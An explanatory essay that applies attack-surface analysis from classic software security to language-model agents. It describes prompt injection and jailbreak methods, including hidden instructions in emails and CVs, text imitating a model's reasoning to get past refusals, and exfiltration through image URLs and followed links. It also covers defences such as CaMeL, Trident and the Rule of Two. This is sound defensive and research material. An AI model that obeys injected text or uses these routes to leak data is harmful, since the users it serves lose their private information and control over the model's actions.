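# The attack surface of AI systems and the line between ordinary and adversarial use

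## What is an attack surface, and what does the idea take for granted?

An attack surface is the set of points in a system that an attacker can use to put data in, take data out or cause damage. The term comes from computer security, where engineers list these points for a web server or a company network, close the ones nobody needs and guard the rest. The glossary entry *attack surface* from NIST, the US standards agency, places these points on the system's boundary.

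People who build and test AI systems have since borrowed the term for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to text. How well it fits depends on what the original analysis needed to work. Everyday usage is little help here. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) read 644 works that use the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The precise definition comes from a short line of research at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University.

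### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the phrase "attack surface" in a magazine article in 2003. At the time, people usually judged whether one release of a program was safer than the last by counting the bugs found in its code or its mentions in public security bulletins. Howard, Pincus and Wing objected to both counts in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. A bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. A bulletin count ignores how a particular machine is set up. The three proposed counting "attack opportunities" instead, meaning features of a running system that attackers are likely to use, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw behind them.

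The researchers' list for Windows had 20 kinds of feature, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone may alter, each with a weight that counted towards a total score. An open socket added 1.0. A service (a program running in the background) added 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with an administrator's powers, so the worst kind added 2.1. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after the researchers applied a security checklist that switched off services and removed accounts. The score for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines locked down in this way had escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server.

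Howard and colleagues warned against relying on total scores. Adding the number of sockets to the number of accounts mixes units, and two systems with opposite weaknesses can get the same score. They said comparing Windows with Linux would be "a big mistake" because the list of features and the likely attackers would differ.

### Methods, channels and data items

The Windows list depended on Howard's knowledge of Windows. When Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon tried the same approach on Linux, they found no systematic way to choose the features or set the weights. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) therefore replaced the hand-made list with a definition based on the program itself.

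Their definition covers three kinds of resource. *Methods* are the functions in the program's code. *Channels* are the connections through which an outsider reaches the program, such as a network socket. *Data items* persist from one run to the next and can be used by both the program and the outsider, such as files, cookies and database records. A method that receives data from outside is an *entry point*, and one that sends data out is an *exit point*. Either can be indirect. For example, if a web server's login function passes a password to an authentication function, the login function is a direct entry point and the authentication function is an indirect one.

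A plain count of these resources would mislead, because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata and colleagues gave each one a *damage potential-effort ratio*. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using the resource. For a method it depends on the privilege with which the method runs, since an attacker who takes over a method gains that privilege; for a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type. Effort is the work of acquiring the access rights that the resource requires. Writing *der* for the ratio, and M, C and I for the sets of methods, channels and data items on the surface, the measure is three separate sums:

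⟨ Σ der(m) for all m in M,  Σ der(c) for all c in C,  Σ der(d) for all d in I ⟩

The total does not count known flaws. A large total means that an attacker could exploit whatever bugs exist more easily and do more damage, not that the program has many bugs. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) connect this to ordinary risk estimates, which multiply the consequence of an event by its probability. Here, the probability is the chance that a given method contains an exploitable flaw. Because that chance is hard to estimate, they set it to 1 for every method and add up only the consequences.

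### Two file servers compared

The 2007 study applied the measure to two File Transfer Protocol (FTP) servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2. FTP is an old standard for moving files between computers. For privilege, the researchers assigned 5 to root (the all-powerful account on a Unix machine), 4 to a special account named proftpd and 3 to an ordinary logged-in user. For access rights, they assigned 5 to root, 3 to a logged-in user and 1 to anyone who can connect without an account of their own. A method that runs as root therefore counts 5/1 = 5 if it is open to anyone, and 5/3, or about 1.67, if it requires a login.

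| Server | Method runs as | Who can reach it | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | root | root | 16 | 5/5 | 16.00 |
| ProFTPD | root | logged-in user | 25 | 5/3 | 41.67 |
| ProFTPD | root | anyone | 27 | 5/1 | 135.00 |
| ProFTPD | proftpd | logged-in user | 10 | 4/3 | 13.33 |
| ProFTPD | proftpd | anyone | 19 | 4/1 | 76.00 |
| ProFTPD | proftpd | anonymous user | 10 | 4/1 | 40.00 |
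| Wu-FTPD | root | logged-in user | 11 | 5/3 | 18.33 |
| Wu-FTPD | root | anyone | 39 | 5/1 | 195.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | logged-in user | logged-in user | 14 | 3/3 | 14.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | logged-in user | anonymous user | 14 | 3/1 | 42.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | logged-in user | guest | 41 | 3/1 | 123.00 |

The published results are ⟨312.99, 1.00, 18.90⟩ for ProFTPD and ⟨392.33, 1.00, 17.60⟩ for Wu-FTPD. (ProFTPD's rows add up to 322.00, so the published 312.99 looks like a mistake, but the ranking stays the same.) ProFTPD is less exposed through its methods, the two are equally exposed through their channels, and Wu-FTPD is slightly less exposed through its files. An administrator still has to decide which of the three matters most on a particular machine.

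The result on methods agrees with the history of the two programs, since several of ProFTPD's developers had spent years fixing Wu-FTPD before they wrote a new server with security in mind. The result also depends on the numbers chosen for privilege and access levels. When Manadhata and colleagues put 17 points between neighbouring privilege levels and 6 between neighbouring access levels, ProFTPD scored worse, at 1785.3 against Wu-FTPD's 1672.1. With only one or two points between privilege levels, Wu-FTPD was always worse. The ranking therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much more harm someone with root privileges can do than an ordinary user.

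An engineer can calculate the effect of a change directly. If Wu-FTPD's developers rewrote its 39 openly reachable root methods to run with an ordinary user's privilege, each would count 3 instead of 5, and the method total would drop by 78, to 314.33. Putting the same methods behind a login, with their privilege unchanged, would lower the total by 130. Closing a port lowers the channel total. Cyrus, one of two mail servers the study also measured, kept an extra port open so that users could edit their mail filters. Without that port, its channel total would fall from 3.25 to 2.25, and the methods that outsiders could reach only through that port would no longer count toward its method total.

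Changes of this kind have stopped real attacks. The Sasser worm broke into Windows 2000 and Windows XP through a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, so the worm did not affect that version.

### Smaller is not always safer

Sasser is a single case, and the broader evidence was thin at first. In the 2007 study's survey of twenty system administrators, 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, but nobody had yet checked the FTP totals against actual attacks.

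*Some vulnerabilities are different than others* (Nayak, Marino and colleagues, 2014) analyzed nearly 300 million field reports from security software on more than six million machines. Attackers had exploited no more than 35% of the publicly known flaws in any product studied. The paper also points out that adding a security mechanism to an operating system can make the system safer while enlarging its attack surface. Antivirus software is an obvious case because it reads untrusted files with high privilege. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) likewise notes that uninstalling a security program shrinks the attack surface without necessarily improving security.

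Nayak and colleagues proposed measuring the *exercised* attack surface, the number of distinct flaws that attackers try to exploit on a machine in a given month. This describes past attacks well, but as Pendleton and colleagues note, attackers may next year attack a part of the surface they have so far left alone.

The sums have a weakness, which Manadhata and Wing illustrate with an invented case. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores worse than a system with a single entry point at 999, although most people would feel safer with the first. They answer that the measure is for comparing similar programs, where such extremes should not arise. That is fair for two FTP servers, but it means a buyer can learn very little from the total when there is no similar program to compare.

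### Four things the analysis assumes

Attack surface calculations rely on some assumptions about software that the researchers seldom had to argue for, because the assumptions hold well enough for a file server.

The most basic assumption is that someone can list the entry points. In the FTP study, the researchers searched the source code for calls to a fixed set of standard functions that read input or write output. They had no tool for tracing indirect entry points automatically, so they described their totals as underestimates. Later work suggests that earlier lists left out a lot. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) examined 1,444 vulnerability reports and weakness catalogue entries and identified 254 kinds of attack surface component that earlier research had missed. Still, each addition was something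 definite that an engineer could look for, such as a plugin or a configuration file.

Analysts also assume that a program can tell valid input from invalid. Howard and colleagues give the standard example of a program meant to process any input of up to 512 bytes and report an error for anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can hide code in a longer input, and the program may run it. Adding a single comparison fixes this, because the program can tell good input from bad by checking the input itself, without knowing who sent it or why.

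Measuring an attack surface can also depend on a distinction between authorised users and attackers. In the FTP calculations, requiring a login cuts a method's contribution by two thirds, which makes sense only if the people with accounts are mostly not attackers. The formal model of 2011 makes no such distinction. Its only user represents the adversary, and Manadhata and Wing count any run of the system in which data enters or leaves as a potential attack. By that definition, a customer who downloads her own file has carried out a potential attack. This causes no problem in a proof that a larger surface allows more potential attacks, but an engineer who has to keep the service running needs some way to tell customers from attackers, usually access rights.

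Finally, someone has to be able to recognise a violation when it happens. Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability through the difference between what a system can do and what its designers intended:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Here Beh stands for the set of all possible runs. An attack is a sequence of actions that uses such a difference and ends in a state the attacker wanted, such as root access on a particular machine. The subtraction needs a statement of what the designers intended, but Manadhata and Wing concede that developers rarely write formal specifications and that an assumption can change after the code has shipped. This hardly matters in the worst cases, because an administrator knows without a specification that a stranger should not have root.

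### How a language model produces text, and how it refuses

All four assumptions are harder to maintain for a language model, because its main input is ordinary language and it accepts any wording. Knowing how the model takes in text and produces an answer helps show where the difficulties arise.

Everything a model reads before it answers is its *context*: the provider's instructions, the user's messages, and any documents or results from tools such as a web search. Software joins these into one sequence and cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence the model, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on text, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris"; after "My favourite colour is", it spreads over many words. The software draws one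 token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as *sampling*. It then adds the token to the end of the context and repeats the calculation for the next one. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a context c, is the product of the steps:

P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions. Providers can reduce the variation by favouring the likeliest tokens more strongly.

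A model trained on a huge body of text can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its provider does not want. Developers therefore add *refusal training*. They train the model on sample requests paired with good answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to make the preferred answer more probable. After this training, the opening words of a refusal are by far the most likely continuation of a request for help with a bomb. Refusal is a learned tendency, not a check against a list of banned topics, and it depends on the whole context, so the wording of a request can strengthen or weaken it.

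Many providers add a *safety classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classifier may therefore still block the answer when someone finds a wording that the model does not refuse.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. The person prompting the model carries out a jailbreak, whereas *prompt injection* involves someone else's text. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024) complained that people were using one name for both. His definitions, reproduced on the web page *Prompt Injection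 versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reserve "prompt injection" for attacks on an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions. A jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the safety filters of the model itself. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that these filters are present whatever application the model serves.

IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an assistant that can edit files and write emails, and a hacker who tricks it into forwarding private documents. The hacker's instructions could arrive in an email that the owner asks the assistant to summarise. The owner is then the victim, having done nothing unusual. The trick can work because, according to Blue41's *prompt injection 101*, the model processes its input as a single block of text without separating instructions from other material.

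The meaning of "prompt injection" is still unsettled. Blue41 calls it "indirect" when a third party plants the text and "direct" when the end user is the attacker, and the direct kind overlaps with jailbreaking. Reserving the term for text planted by a third party is useful in practice because it distinguishes users who attack the system from users whom others attack through it.

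## What happens when attack-surface analysis is applied to a language model?

Suppose a language model runs an assistant that can read a user's mail, search the web and send messages. It is an *agent*, a model that acts through tools over many steps. The model writes text naming a tool and its inputs, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An engineer can list the assistant's attack surface under the headings Manadhata and Wing used for file servers.

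| Resource | In the mail assistant | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Search and read the mailbox | The user |
| Method | Search the web and open pages | The user |
| Method | Send a message | The user |
| Channel | Chat window | The user |
| Channel | Incoming mail | Anyone who knows the address |
| Channel | Web connection | Anyone who publishes a page |
| Data item | Stored mail and contacts | The user |
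| Data item | *System prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context | The developer |

Researchers have drawn up similar lists for agents in general. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists eight entry points and sorts 74 attack papers by the entry points the attacks use. Tool responses are the most common, with 24 papers, and retrieved documents account for 17.

The access column in the mail assistant's list is misleading because it reflects official access rights, which let only the user send a message. With the weights from the FTP study, a method that runs with an ordinary user's privilege and requires that user's login counts 3/3 = 1, so the three methods total 3. But a stranger's email also enters the context, and the model may act on a sentence in it. Anyone who knows the address therefore has some chance of triggering the send tool without logging in, so that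 method counts 3/1 = 3. The same applies to the other two methods, which raises the total to 9. An engineer could lower the FTP server's total by putting a method behind a login, but the assistant's methods are already behind one, and the stranger doesn't need to log in to reach them.

Tracing the flow of data does not narrow the analysis either. An engineer can follow a piece of input through a file server's functions and see where it stops, but in a language model every token in the context can affect every later one, so text from any source can affect the use of any tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes an agent's attack surface as growing with the product of its added tools, memory and channels, not their sum. The mail assistant has three sources of text and three tools, which makes nine routes, and a fourth tool would add three more. This is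 only a rule of thumb, but it explains why a system with few parts can be open to many attacks.

### Valid text and dangerous text look alike

A program can reject an overlong input by measuring it, but no similar check can identify a dangerous sentence in ordinary language. Suppose an assistant that handles a user's email receives the message "Please send the signed contract to our accountants." If the user's manager sent it, the user may well want the assistant to comply. If it came from a stranger who supplied a false address for the accountants, it is an attempted theft. The danger depends on who wrote the sentence and what it means in the context of that mailbox.

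Ignoring every instruction in outside text would not solve the problem, because many such instructions are useful. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, give the example of a checkout page that asks the visitor to log in first. They built 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, each with at least one helpful instruction from a third party, and tested filters designed to spot injected commands. With no filter, an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 53.3% of the tasks. Two filters stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks with one, PIGuard, and none with the other, from the company ProtectAI. A third filter, PromptGuard 2, did not hinder the agent when there was no attack, but 27.2% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 37.8% without it.

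### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name. A website is vulnerable if it builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a name. With *parameterised queries*, the program instead sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name to look up.

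In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model handles everything in its context the same way, by predicting the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve it, the recruiter's request and the hidden instruction are both tokens that affect the prediction. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritise instructions over data, or by marking off the data with labels. But these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL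 injection is.

David C suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its operator should assume that an attack will sometimes work and limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. David C also warns that language models could repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of websites whose builders had mostly ignored the problem.

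Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) draw a milder conclusion in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. They point to training methods that restore some separation between instructions and data. They consider this separation possible but fragile in current systems, and hard to validate when an agent takes many steps.

Models have also become much better at resisting known kinds of attack. Willison reported that in August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 injection attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the agent could recognise a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal part of setting up a project. The result makes a successful attack look much less likely than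 David C's account might suggest. A parameterised query still gives a stronger kind of assurance, because its protection holds for every possible input, including ones nobody has tried.

### Role confusion

Providers' software wraps each part of the context in *role tags*, which identify it as the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers or the output of tools. Training is supposed to give each role a different authority, so that the model treats a command inside an email as information about the email. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether the model keeps these roles separate internally.

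The researchers built *role probes*, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from the numbers a model computes internally for it. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in each of the five tags in turn. Because the words stayed the same, a probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied a probe to a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role, and 83% when they removed all the tags. When they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words, the reasoning still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. Style was enough to produce the internal signal that the tag was supposed to provide. Across four models, messages written in a user's style kept a user score of 76% to 88% even when tagged as tool output.

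To find out whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues took 313 harmful requests and added text that imitated the target model's own reasoning. Another model then rewrote each imitation, keeping the argument but removing phrasing typical of the target. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). Rewriting might have changed something besides style, but the probe readings support the explanation, since the average reasoning score of the added text fell from 79% to 29%.

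In another of their experiments, closer to the mail assistant, an agent had to summarise web pages, some of which contained a command to upload a private file. The researchers varied only the text around the command, using 212 templates. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% in the group where it rated the command most like user text. The entry point, the tool and the permissions were identical in both groups, so the table for the mail assistant would have a single row for both. Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ internally.

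### Listing who can influence the context

If a message's wording matters more than its point of entry, a tester might do better to start with the people who can write the message. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose an *influence map*, which records what each kind of attacker can write and how that text reaches the model. Influence is direct when the attacker talks to the model, and indirect when the attacker leaves text for the model to read later.

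The mail assistant's user has direct influence over it. Anyone who knows the address has indirect influence through the mailbox, as does anyone who runs a website that the assistant opens. Such a map also separates parties that the list of channels groups together, such as the owner, reviewers and advertisers whose text may appear on a single web page. Li and colleagues placed the web-page attacks in their benchmark in advertising banners, because an honest site owner has no reason to attack visitors, while anyone can buy an advertisement.

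The map needs a definition of a successful attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that someone has penetrated an AI system when they can feasibly make it behave in a way that defeats one of its stated objectives. In their example, an assistant sorts a company's security alerts. An attacker plants text in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert. The company misses an intrusion, even though the attacker stole no password and broke into no server. If the assistant misjudges an alert without outside interference, that is a quality failure, not a penetration. Because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, a tester should report how often it succeeded and under what conditions.

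The paper proposes a procedure and illustrates it, but does not try it on a working system. The procedure also requires someone to write down the objectives beforehand. Howard, Pincus and Wing faced the same difficulty in subtracting intended from actual behaviour. An objective like "Send mail only to people the user has named" is easy to test, but one like "Summarise my mail accurately" is much harder.

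### The system prompt as a setting

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studies the system prompt, a part of the context that an outside attacker usually cannot edit. It tested mail agents that decide whether to follow the links in a message. The experiment combined 11 models, 10 system prompts and 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, for 220,000 decisions. The phishing emails were the kind that deceives people and contained no instructions aimed at the model.

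With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from under 1% to 97%, depending only on the system prompt. Averaged over all the models, 7% got through when the prompt stressed security and 55% when it stressed efficiency. But with the security prompt, the agents also blocked 57% of legitimate mail.

Litvak then wrote prompts that told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With these prompts, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both the sender's address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails built that way. It also blocked few legitimate emails partly because 98.4% of those in the test had matching domains. When tested on 100 additional legitimate emails without matching domains,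 such as one from a colleague linking to a shared document, it blocked 72.

Treating the system prompt as part of the attack surface extends the older analysis, which already counted settings. The 2003 Windows score, for example, included whether a service ran by default. But the effect of adding a sentence to a system prompt is harder to predict than the effect of switching off a Windows service. In Litvak's tests, one instruction meant to catch the matching-domain trick raised the false-alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another. A developer therefore has to measure the effect for each combination of prompt and model.

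### Tools, permissions and exits

The assistant's tools are still ordinary software, so the traditional analysis works for them. An engineer can list what each tool does, decide which permissions it needs and remove the rest. The assistant's login to the mail server is not enough to set these limits, because a valid credential does not establish which specific actions the agent may take (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

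Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent can leak its user's secrets if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The mail assistant meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, whatever the attacker writes. In most of the real cases Willison collected, vendors blocked the route for sending information out but left the model as easy to trick as before.

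Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate externally. The third is broader than Willison's exit condition because it also covers an attacker who wants the assistant to delete an important message.

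Meta's example is a mail assistant, and each way of following the rule restricts it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which makes it useless for messages from new contacts. It could work without access to private data, which suits a test environment but not a real mailbox. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Most users could probably accept this third restriction.

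Preventing data theft is hard because data can leave a system in many ways. A tool that loads an image or opens a link can send stolen data out in the web address. Willison describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could include images from outside websites, so opening one could pass data to whoever ran the website. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses from the user, addresses from search results, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 a researcher showed that a malicious site could use those links to extract a user's name, city and employer, one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

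These were flaws in definite rules, and engineers could find and fix them as in other software. OpenAI took the same approach with Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing web requests to stop stolen data from leaving. OpenAI states that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer in this mode.

Another common safeguard is to ask the user to approve each risky action, but people approve too readily. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and the experimenters replaced one of its permission requests with one for a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of the commands.

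### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stricter approach changes which part of the system reads the mail. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. David C recommends a similar rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's email, for example, the assistant should not be able to search the mailbox, because the stranger couldn't.

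In a design called *plan-then-execute*, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then send a message to the manager's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the message contains.

The *dual-LLM* design splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a label, and the privileged model uses the label without seeing the address. The quarantined model can still be manipulated. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that if it drafts a reply to an attacker's email, the draft could contain hidden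 private data or instructions aimed at the user's colleagues.

### The cost in usefulness

These designs work well when the user's request specifies the task, but badly for a request such as "deal with the caterer's email", because the assistant has to read the email to find out what the task is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought that a mail assistant would rarely need to let untrusted text determine its actions, but later tests suggest that preventing this can make an assistant much less useful.

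CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies the separation strictly. Its privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted text comes in. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on their open-ended tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks with any of the four models they report in detail.

*Trident* (2026) describes a design meant to recover some of the lost usefulness. One model plans, another reads untrusted text, and a third writes the permissions for the task using only the user's request and other trusted material. Ordinary software checks every step. The planner never sees the untrusted text, but it can ask the reading model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice.

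This makes the attacker's influence measurable. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. If b bits reach the planner in total, including signals such as a refused action, then for fixed trusted inputs and randomness an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, however they word the email. Three yes-or-no answers allow at most eight. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer. It is the nearest thing so far to a calculated attack surface for such an assistant, but it is loose in practice. On tasks where the content affects the plan, a typical run used at least 24 bits, enough for nearly 17 million courses of action. The limits had no effect in the main tests, and most of the protection came from hiding the text, restricting permissions and asking the user.

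The paper compares several designs on two sets of tasks. In AgentDojo, an established benchmark, the request usually determines the plan. The researchers built the second set, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan nearly always depends on untrusted content. The results below are for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers chose older models because the newest ones have learned to resist the attacks in such benchmarks. FIDES is another design that hides untrusted values from the planner, and it lets users approve actions that its rules would otherwise block.

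| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL halves the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes and prevents nearly all the content-driven ones. The agent stays much more useful with Trident, and with other models it completed up to 74.2% of the content-driven tasks under attack. Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject task, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent, and asks for approval about once per task.

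The last column assumes the user grants every request. If users reject every request that shows the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack on Trident succeeds. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so the figures in the table are probably closer to what a busy user would get.

*INFUSE* (2026) found less benefit from such controls when it adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that run commands on a computer. In Progent, a model writes and updates rules for tool use. Neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks, and the Progent adaptation cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations.

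These designs have very little basis for blocking an attack when the user gives outside text authority over the assistant. If the user says "do what Jane's email says", no rule can always separate Jane's wishes from an attacker's additions. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved everything. Permissions can still limit the loss. In one of the paper's examples, the employer's rules allow payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors already on file. An attacker who takes over the email might trigger an extra payment to one of those vendors, or have an event's attendee list shared with everyone at the company, but could not have money sent to an account that is not on file.

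## Can any input really elicit an undesired output?

Designs like Trident start from the assumption that some wording will get past a model's training. People often put the point more strongly and say that any input can elicit an undesired output, meaning here one that breaks the provider's rules. That sentence can make three separate claims:

- Every undesired output has some input that elicits it.
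- No recognisable class of inputs contains all the dangerous ones, so no filter can block them all without also blocking harmless requests.
- Every input, however innocent, carries some chance of a bad output.

One claim can be true while the others are false. Suppose a model reveals a secret only when someone types a certain password. Some input then elicits the secret, but a filter that blocks the password catches every dangerous input, and all other inputs are safe.

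### A small chance on every input

To choose the next token, a model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. For token i with score sᵢ:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) point out in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that every token has some chance of coming next, because its probability is computed from an exponential, and the exponential of any finite number is positive. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Under this rule, a request for a cake recipe has some chance of producing instructions for a bomb.

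The chance of an undesired output can be too small to matter. If the output starts with three tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rest are almost certain to follow, the model will produce it about once in a billion requests. If 100 of its tokens are that unlikely, the probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰.

Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out the usual methods. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and *min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give low-scoring tokens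 a probability of exactly zero.

Each of these methods makes some answers impossible in a given context. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". If p is 0.95, "is" alone meets the target, and the probability of reasonable continuations such as "was" drops to zero. Every input therefore carries some chance of a bad output under plain softmax sampling, but not necessarily once a developer cuts off unlikely tokens.

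A cut-off gives limited protection because it removes tokens based on how rare they are, not whether they are harmful, and a token that is rare after one prompt may be likely after another. It also doesn't prevent a bad answer whose tokens are all fairly likely. How often innocent requests produce such answers has to be measured.

An attacker usually needs more than a tiny chance of success. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) distinguishes between reaching a sentence with some positive probability and reaching it almost surely, and calls a model "controllable" only in the second case. Repeated attempts can make up some of the difference. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

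### An input for every output

A mathematical function is *surjective* if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab asked whether this is true of trained neural networks. Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, which then passes through a stack of layers. In most modern designs, each part of a layer rescales its input x to a standard size, written LN(x), computes some function f of the result, and adds the original input back:

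g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

An input x produces a chosen output y if x equals y − f(LN(x)). The rescaling keeps LN(x) within fixed limits, so f can shift the result only by a limited amount. The rule "replace x with y − f(LN(x))" therefore sends every point of a large enough ball to a point in the same ball. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is an input that produces y. The argument works for whatever f the model learned, so safety training cannot eliminate every input that produces y.

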